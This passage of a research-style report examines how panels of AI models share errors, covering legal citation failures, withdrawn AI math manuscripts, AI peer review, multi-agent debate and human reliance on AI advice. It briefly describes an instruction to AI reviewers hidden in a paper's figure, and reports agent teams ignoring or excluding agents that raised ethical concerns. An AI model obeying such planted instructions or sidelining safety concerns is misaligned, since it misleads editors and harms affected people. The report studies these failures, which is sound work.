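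Wilner could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, they sent a new version that removed those two but kept the other AI-generated errors. Nine of the original 27 citations were faulty, according to *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). If the nine include the two that Wilner had queried, seven remained in the new version. The lawyers admitted using AI only after Wilner ordered them to explain why they should not be punished, and the two firms had to pay $31,100, as Legal Newsline reported.

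*Lacey* is weak evidence about models that agree, because nobody used one product to check another, and the published accounts do not identify which product produced each error. It is better evidence about critique chains. The second firm treated the outline as finished research, and when a critic named two faults, the revisers fixed those two and left the rest. A model that revises a draft against a list of criticisms can easily do the same and fix only what is listed. Wilner's query was real verification, but it covered only two citations, and the lawyers' reply that they had "addressed and updated" the citations made it sound as if the whole brief had been checked.

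The California court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else.

### One sign error, three withdrawn papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction from that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating one outdated citation.

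After the three withdrawals, 719 of the 722 papers (99.6 per cent) remained in place, including the 14 revised ones. This is a strong result for a collection of this size and difficulty, and far better than Aletheia's record on the Erdős problems a year earlier. But people can't read 700 research papers in one day, so three is a minimum count of the serious errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more would probably turn up.

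The amount of checking varied between manuscripts. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Alex Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The paper with the sign error almost certainly had no complete machine-checked proof, although this is an inference from how proof checkers work and OpenAI did not announce it. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and if the theorem had passed by some other route, OpenAI could have corrected the text and kept the paper. It is less certain that the two papers that depended on the first also lacked formal proofs. A formal proof can assume an earlier result, in which case Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows if that result holds, so either paper could have had a valid formal proof and still failed because of the error in the first.

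A panel of models could miss the error in the same way. If ten of them reviewed one of the dependent papers and took the construction from the first paper as given, all ten could correctly report that each new step followed, but none would have checked the construction. The withdrawals also show why counting papers can mislead. One mistake caused all three papers to fail, and before anyone noticed it, the two later papers might have looked like further support for the first.

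### Eight AI reviewers for one paper

Scientific conferences already use AI reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Replacing several human reviewers with several models is a bigger step, because a committee is supposed to notice what any one member misses.

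Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They had up to eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review the papers, and compared the results with the conferences' records. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did. All eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, so the other seven models added the equivalent of about 1.4 to 2 reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

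A panel equivalent to nearly three human reviewers is still useful, since many conferences give a paper only three or four. But an editor who treated eight favourable scores as eight independent opinions would be far too confident.

The eight models together also failed to mention 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Part of this gap comes from the way Wei and colleagues counted. Their main measure leaves out problems that only the models noticed, and human reviewers may have raised points that were trivial or wrong. Two human committees would also miss many of each other's points. The figure therefore shows that the panel can't replace the human reviews, but not which reviews were better.

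The models' judgements did not become independent again at later stages. When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, much as Shu's code judges became unanimous with almost no gain in accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independence and improved the panel's scores.

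The researchers then had nine models act as adjudicators, reading the reviews and recommending whether to accept each paper. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8 per cent when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

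The 5.4-point difference is not a reliable measure of extra error, though the headline implies that it is. The conference based its decision on those same human reviews. An adjudicator who reads them has most of the material behind the decision, and should match it more often even if the AI reviews are just as good. Conference decisions are also noisy, because human reviewers often disagree. The 11.2 per cent is better evidence that nine adjudicators can unanimously disagree with the conference's decision than that the adjudicators were wrong.

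### Planted errors and missing information

An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows what is wrong with each paper. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so the other systems found 22 of the 29 that the best one missed.

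Litvak's result for a panel is much better than Wei and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Litvak pooled lists of faults, so only one system had to notice an error. Wei and colleagues' figure of 2.4 to 3.0 reviewers concerns scores, where averaging can hide what only one reviewer noticed. The errors also differ, because a planted error has a definite location, while a human reviewer's complaint may be a matter of judgement. Litvak did not count false alarms, so an editor might have to sort through many invented faults to find the 93 real ones.

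All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can catch a false number when it contradicts another number on the page, but usually has to know what ought to be there to notice a missing sentence. The library's May report was misleading in the same way, because it left out e-books without saying so. Seven errors are too few to show that models are generally worse with omissions, but a panel that reads only the submitted text will have trouble noticing them.

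Models may also miss the same problems because they focus on the same parts of a text. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026), a study of 2,000 papers, found that recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4 per cent for human reviewers. People mostly criticised the presentation and the central idea, while the models criticised technical details. The models' criticisms can be valuable, since human reviewers often skip the appendix. But if every model on a panel has this bias, adding another will probably produce more technical criticisms and little more scrutiny of the central idea.

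Authors can exploit such habits. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a cruder trick, in which a published paper had an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in one of its figures. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so people were unlikely to see it. Every model that read the figure could receive the same instruction, so adding more models to the panel would offer no protection.

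Human reviews may be growing more alike too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and concluded that they had become less independent in content as well as wording. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written explain only part of the change, because overlap also rose among the others. Reviewers may be using AI in ways that the detector misses. The comparison over time is weaker because the earlier samples contain final reviews, while those from 2026 onwards contain reviews from the discussion phase. Only the step from 2026 to 2027 compares reviews from the same stage.

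Two reviews of one paper may overlap because both reviewers noticed a real fault. More worryingly, the *Position* paper reports that AI reviews at ICLR 2026 also agreed excessively across different papers. Different papers are less likely to have the same faults, so some of the shared criticisms probably came from the models' habits.

AI reviews can still be good individually. King and Worthington compared them with reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good, and the AI reviews came out ahead on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.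 An editor could reasonably prefer an AI review to any single human one and still gain little from ordering seven more, because good reviews are not necessarily independent of one another.

### What failed runs have in common

Court records leave out the briefs that were correct, but researchers who run multi-agent systems themselves can record both successes and failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of records from such runs, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues, which named weak verification, poor system design and agents working at cross purposes as sources of failure. Pitre and colleagues then studied 3,211 failed debates of their own, on subjects from medicine to programming. They used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so their evidence comes from experiments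 with mostly modest models, not from logs of commercial use.

They found failures to correct an error in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates and problems with how the group reached agreement in 83.4 per cent. The first figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct something. A comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative:

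| Problem found in the debate | Debates that ended correctly | Debates that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Mistakes in reasoning were as common in the successful debates as in the failed ones. The failures differed in that the group settled early or kept a wrong view of the question, as the copies in the library example did. This finding may partly reflect hindsight, because early agreement looks efficient when the answer is right and premature when it is wrong. Pitre and colleagues tried to limit this by hiding the outcome from the model that labelled the successful debates. Human annotators also described 200 failed debates without seeing the list of categories, and 93.4 per cent of the errors they identified fitted one of the list's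 detailed labels.

Access to evidence made the largest difference. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents search for those documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

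### The errors nobody counted

Publicised cases can't show how common such errors are, because the number that becomes public depends on both the drafting and the checking. Suppose lawyers in one state file 10,000 briefs, and AI puts an invented citation into 500 of the drafts. If the lawyers' checks catch 90 per cent of these, 50 reach a judge, and if judges notice half, 25 become public. In a second state, only 100 of 10,000 drafts contain an invented citation, but the checks catch only half. Again 50 reach a judge and 25 become public, although the first state had five times as many faulty drafts.

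The missing cases also bias any judgement of how well a second model catches errors. When Claude finds a false quotation in a ChatGPT draft and the lawyer deletes it, no court hears of it. *Noland* shows that a check by other models can fail badly, but court rulings can't show how often such checks succeed.

Auditing every document in a collection gives a better estimate, at least of the errors that were not caught. Retraction Watch reported that Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. They found such references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, though the timing alone does not prove that the tools caused it.

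Even this audit would have missed the main fault in *Noland*, which was invented quotations attributed to real sources. The published papers also cannot show how many false references authors and reviewers removed before publication, or how often a second model had approved the ones that remained.

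## Tests of systems designed to expose shared errors

People can't check every answer a panel gives, so researchers have built systems that try to identify the agreed answers most likely to be wrong, or to keep the models from settling on a wrong answer. Most of these systems have shown some benefit in tests, but they require very different resources, such as known answers, extra computation or a person's time.

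### Passing doubtful questions to a person

A system can *abstain*, which means passing a question to a person instead of answering it. Agreement is a poor guide to when it should abstain, because the models can all agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, instead use the models' reported uncertainty after a debate. They set the cut-off with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent.

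In one system, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate a multiple-choice question. Each model states a probability for every option, and a program averages the three. The answer set contains every option whose average probability is at least a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the program first runs the panel on n questions with known answers. It scores each question as 1 minus the average probability of the right answer, so a high score means the panel considered the right answer unlikely. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answer sets that the user will allow to miss the right answer. If that score is q, the cut-off is 1 − q.

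With 99 calibration questions and an α of 5 per cent, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th lowest score. If q is 0.96, every option with an average probability of at least 4 per cent stays in the set. The library question has three options: lending rose by 20 per cent, rose by 16.7 per cent, or did not rise. If the panel's average probabilities for these are 92, 2 and 6 per cent, all three models may vote for 20 per cent, but the set also contains the right answer, that lending did not rise, and the question goes to a person with both options. If the averages are 97, 2 and 1 per cent, the set contains only "20 per cent", and the system gives that wrong answer without consulting a person.

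The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time, averaged over questions like those used for calibration. Sets with only one answer may be right less often than that. The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, for example because more of them have false premises.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the system on 4,158 ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of these, and after debate they reached a wrong consensus on 469 of those (23.9 per cent). They also reached a wrong consensus on 117 questions on which they had agreed from the start, for a total of 586. With the target at 95 per cent, the system flagged 480 of the 586 (81.9 per cent) for human review.

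It also flagged 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 questions on which the models had correctly agreed. A reviewer would therefore have to check about 39 per cent of all unanimous answers, and would find more than two right answers for every wrong one. About 4 per cent of the unreviewed unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 15 per cent of unanimous answers overall.

The results varied a lot by subject:

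| Subject | Wrong consensuses | Share of them flagged | Share of right consensuses flagged | Average number of answers in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% | 1.3 |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% | 1.8 |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% | 3.8 |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.9 |

In law, the system flagged nearly everything and typically left the reviewer with seven of the ten options, which is little help. In mathematics, it caught only four of the 35 cases where the panel agreed on a wrong answer. The panel's vote was right on about 94 per cent of the mathematics questions, so the sets of options could come close to the 95 per cent target while missing nearly all the errors.

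A much simpler rule did about as well. The system acted only if the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95 per cent, which caught 79.4 per cent of the wrong consensuses but also flagged 26.8 per cent of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and the list of candidate answers, but it is not clearly better at finding errors.

Debate can also reduce the uncertainty that the method relies on. With a stricter target of 99 per cent, the average set in chemistry grew from 7.1 options before the debate to 8.3 after it. The models had become more confident in their errors and assigned almost no probability to the right answer, so the program had to include nearly every option to meet the target. This fits Shu's finding that outside verification should come before debate. The full procedure requires 12 model calls per question, calibration questions for each subject,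 and the reviewers' time.

### Letting a minority overrule the majority

When a panel of models is split, a system might be able to tell from the debate whether the dissenter is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six tests. After debating, the models were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

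The researchers compared two ways of deciding when to side with the dissenter. In one, GPT-4o read the whole debate and chose the answer. In the other, a gate made the decision. The gate is a set of decision trees, which is much simpler than a language model, trained on debates whose right answers are known. It uses 22 features of each debate, including how often each side changed its answer, whether the dissenter raised new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. It overrules the majority only if the estimated chance that the dissenter is right exceeds a cut-off.

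| Method | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained gate | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o recognised more of the correct dissenters than the gate did, but it overruled the majority far too often. The researchers attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but the gate also had known answers and a cut-off that made it cautious. A model arbiter with the same advantages might have done better. The gate also depends partly on GPT-4o, since eight of its features are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments. Without those features, it made 32 correct overrides and seven wrong ones.

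The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for each test that gave the best result on the same questions they used to report the gain. A gate that never acts has a gain of zero, so this procedure could hardly have produced a loss on any test. With a single cut-off for all six tests, the best gain was 1.1 points. The gate also needs hundreds of debates with known answers, and it can act only if a model dissents. On about 16 per cent of the questions, none of the models finished with the right answer, so no override could have helped.

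A veto is simpler if the panel only has to approve or reject work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes 14 models that checked the output of other models and tended to approve too much of it. Under a majority rule, the panel's largest error across six models was 14.8 per cent. When any four rejections were enough to mark an output as invalid, the largest error fell to 2.8 per cent. A veto suits a panel that is too lenient, but it would make an overly strict panel reject even more good work.

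### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues use paired claims, which can prove some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs:

| How the models answer | Pairs | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept only the true statement | 85 | Consistent agreement |
| Both accept only the false statement | 4 | Consistent agreement |
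| Both accept both statements | 6 | A contradiction |
| One accepts only the true statement, the other only the false one | 5 | Disagreement |

The contradictions reveal six of the ten shared errors, but the other four look like correct answers. Without an answer key, the user knows only that there are between six and 95 shared errors, since all 89 consistent agreements could in principle be wrong.

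The test is therefore weakest on models that rarely contradict themselves. In the library example, such a model that accepts "Readers borrowed more in June than in May" will reject "Readers did not borrow more in June than in May", so the test will not detect the false premise.

Gorbett and colleagues ran the test on 15 open models. It exposed 71 to 98 per cent of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset, but this was partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the test exposed 30 to 78 per cent. With the correction, on three of the four datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of what two models both accepted was false, but only 2 to 11 per cent of it could be proved false from the contradictions.

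The test needs only one extra question per claim, but the two statements must be opposites in the strict sense that exactly one is true. "The library recorded more loans in June" and "Readers borrowed no more in June than in May" are both true in the library example, although they sound like opposites. Two models that judged them correctly would accept both, and the test would wrongly count this as a shared error.

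Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find shared errors that contradictions do not reveal. It ranks the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on claims from the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on other datasets. When a detector trained on other data ranked claims from TruthfulQA, 40 per cent of those in the top tenth were shared errors, compared with 36 per cent of claims picked at random. In 67 of 428 tests on new datasets, the ranking was worse than chance.

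A detector that read only one model's internal activity worked as well as one that read both. Detection therefore seems to rely on signs of each model's own errors, not on a pattern that appears only when two models fail together. Both detectors also require access to internal activity, which users of commercial models rarely have.

### Managing the discussion

Some remedies change the discussion itself. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller for hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent has facts that the others lack. After each message, the agents report how probable they think each answer is. The controller then estimates how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the agents are agreeing too early. It chooses one of four moves:

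- challenge the leading answer
- ask an agent to explain a disagreement
- ask for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned
- ask a quiet agent to share what it knows

For the first two moves, it calls on the agent whose view differs most from the group's. For the other two, it calls on the agent that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, groups with the best controller, which followed fixed rules, solved an average of 83 per cent of the HiddenBench tasks. Groups whose agents took turns solved 26 per cent, and single agents with all the facts solved about 70 per cent. These figures may not be exactly comparable, because the controller's scores are all consistent with a test on 45 tasks, while the others come from an earlier run that appears to have used all 65. Even if every task solved by turn-taking were among those 45, it would have scored below 40 per cent on them, so the improvement over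 turn-taking is large.

The elaborate controller may not have been necessary. Li and colleagues had already got nearly perfect results on three of these tasks by having every GPT-4.1 agent disclose all its facts at the start. Babu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they removed the move that asks quiet agents for facts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking agents what they know, which takes far less computation than Consilience. To check a proposed move, the controller tries all four possible moves and compares the results. With four agents, that takes roughly 20 model calls for each message added to the discussion.

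Consilience also uses conformal prediction, but its guarantee covers only the moves, so the final answer can still be wrong. At a given stage of the discussion, the proposed move will usually be nearly as good as the best of the four, by the controller's own measure of progress.

Yoa and colleagues saved computation by having a lead model consult another only when it was unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, their system scored 87.2 per cent and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven samples scored 86.4 per cent with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8 per cent with 11,800. A single answer from the model scored 80.0 per cent.

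The confident errors that such a system lets through may be fairly common. In an analysis of 2,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, only 85.5 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 0.99 were right. The true figure may be higher, because the marking program may have rejected some correct answers on MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0 per cent on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, but 79.8 per cent on a set containing only the hardest ones.

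When Wang, Xie and colleagues gave more weight to confident models in a debate, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.4 points. Their debates also show that diversity has limits, since three models from different developers still reached a wrong consensus in nearly a quarter of their disputes. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found only a small gain from mixing model families. Babu and colleagues report that their controller also worked with mixed groups, but that weak models remained poor at drawing out evidence.

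### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Agents can also miss a problem because each assumes the problem is outside its task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents pursued business goals more successfully than single agents but behaved less ethically. In the consulting tasks, some agents ignored other agents that raised ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations.

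In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested ways to close this gap. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose between the two goals.

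Either a single agent did the whole task, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Mutual review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested peer review among coders, a dedicated reviewer for each coder, and review of everything by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not eliminate the gap.

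Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the finished program's safety and let it change anyone's files. This helped with three of the five models but had mixed results with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification given to all the coders. It brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level. It also did best on a second programming task, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

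The lead seems to have helped mainly by making an agent more likely to try to fix harmful results. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher for teams with a lead than for ordinary teams. The difference fell to 18 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program and noticed harm, and to 6 after also accounting for attempts to fix the harm. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link look stronger, although each label had to be supported with a quotation. On the second task, the link was clear only with Opus 4.7.

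This experiment measured safe conduct, so it doesn't show that a named lead would make a panel's factual answers more accurate. The sepsis task has no single right solution. It involves a tradeoff between catching more cases and spending less, and the single agent's choice served as the standard. A more cautious team also spends more per patient. It seems plausible that an agent assigned to open the sources would catch errors that ordinary reviewers miss, but the experiment didn't test this, and all the models were versions of Claude.

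### Which remedies bring in new evidence

Most of these systems rearrange what the models already think. Some can also bring in evidence about the question itself:

| Remedy | Evidence it adds about the question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | None, unless the person who receives the question finds some | Known answers for calibration, and reviewers' time |
| Overriding or vetoing the majority | None | Debates with known answers for a trained gate, or more good work rejected under a veto |
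| Asking about a claim and its opposite | None from outside, but it can reveal a contradiction | A second question for each claim, with a valid opposite |
| Debate only when confidence is low | None, unless the second model knows something new | Extra computation on uncertain questions |
| Consilience | Facts that one agent had but the others did not | Many extra model calls |
| A named safety lead | Test results, if the lead tests the finished work | One agent's time, and more cautious choices |

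Calibration and training use outside evidence, because they require known answers. But those answers show how reliable the panel was on other questions, and the user's question may differ from them.

In the library example, Consilience would help if one of the agents had the June report, and a named lead would help if its duties included opening that report. Abstention would help only if the models left enough probability on the right answer for the system to flag the question. The person reviewing the flagged question would then have to look up the loans, not just choose the more convincing listed answer.

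## Trials with people who review AI answers

Several of the systems in the last section end by passing doubtful questions to a person. This helps only if the person can tell when the models are wrong. In most trials people are bad at this, and agreement among AI advisers makes them worse. They do better when they learn afterwards which answers were right.

### How often people follow wrong advice

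In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the readers had some reason to trust the rest. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the share for very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

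Chatbots have a similar effect. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the first, some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on only about half the puzzles, but when they opened it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

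That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the same wrong answer without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a fairer measure. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an assistant with a good record 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. When they never saw the correct answers, they did not learn from the conversations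 which assistant to trust. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them at once whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, so they still followed more than half of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Most people who review AI answers at work probably get little such feedback. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the share of puzzles that regular users of the chatbot got right when it was wrong, from 20.4 per cent with unlimited time to 12.1 per cent.

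These are artificial tasks with far more wrong advice than most people meet in practice. A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had or had not used a chatbot before the consultation. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, so the physicians were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

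### When several advisers agree

People who review a panel's answers also see how the models voted. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

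The table gives the results for panels of three.

| Task | Switched to the advisers' answer, all three agreed | Switched, advisers split two to one | Kept a right answer when all three were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people who started with the right answer gave it up about four times in five when all three advisers contradicted them. It made some sense to follow a unanimous panel, because these panels were right more often when they agreed. People also made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks (73.7 against 70.6 per cent on income), but five advisers were not significantly better than one.

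When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, the share of people who switched to the majority's answer fell from 67 to 38 per cent in the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 per cent in the dating task. When the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy on any task, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the split confused people. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculated that even good panels often look divided, so this would be a problem in practice.

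Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested how agreement between AI assessments affects people when it gives no information about accuracy. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the third assessment, and half also saw the first two. The researchers chose the cars so that the third assessment was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the first two agreed.

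| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First two assessments agreed, but participants did not see them | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| First two assessments agreed, and participants saw them | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| First two assessments disagreed, but participants did not see them | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| First two assessments disagreed, and participants saw them | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while showing disagreement had no effect. Accuracy on the cars where the assessments agreed still rose by 3.8 points, because the advice was right three times in four. A company that measured only average accuracy would conclude that showing agreement had helped, even though users caught a third fewer of the errors in the advice.

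The wrong advice in each group came from only eight listings, so the exact figures could change with other cars. All three assessments also came from the same model, so they were closer to one opinion than three, though most people would presumably see them as separate opinions.

### Explanations that sound right

Mishra and colleagues also gave half the participants a written explanation of the advice. The explanation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not make them reject wrong advice more often (37.7 per cent with an explanation and 40.0 without). The explanations described how the AI had reached its view and added no new evidence about the car.

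Explanations may help doctors more, because doctors can compare them with what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a scan and a short description. One group worked alone, and three others received GPT-4's diagnosis in different forms. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning.

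Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find its errors. But physicians may have done better because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80 per cent compared with 75 for the plain diagnosis and 65 for the first item on the list. The reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Those were also the cases where the AI's help made the least difference, so either explanation remains possible.

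### AI debate before human judges

In a debate before a judge, a debater has a reason to point out errors in an answer. Early results depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates did not help judges with reading-comprehension questions in 2022. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues used this arrangement in 2024 and found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker models as judges instead of people, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

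Later trials tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start out wrong, usually by comparing it with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made this comparison using claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6 per cent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser. Just under two thirds of these judges started out right in each condition, so about one in seven right answers became wrong after a debate and more than one in three after a session with one adviser.

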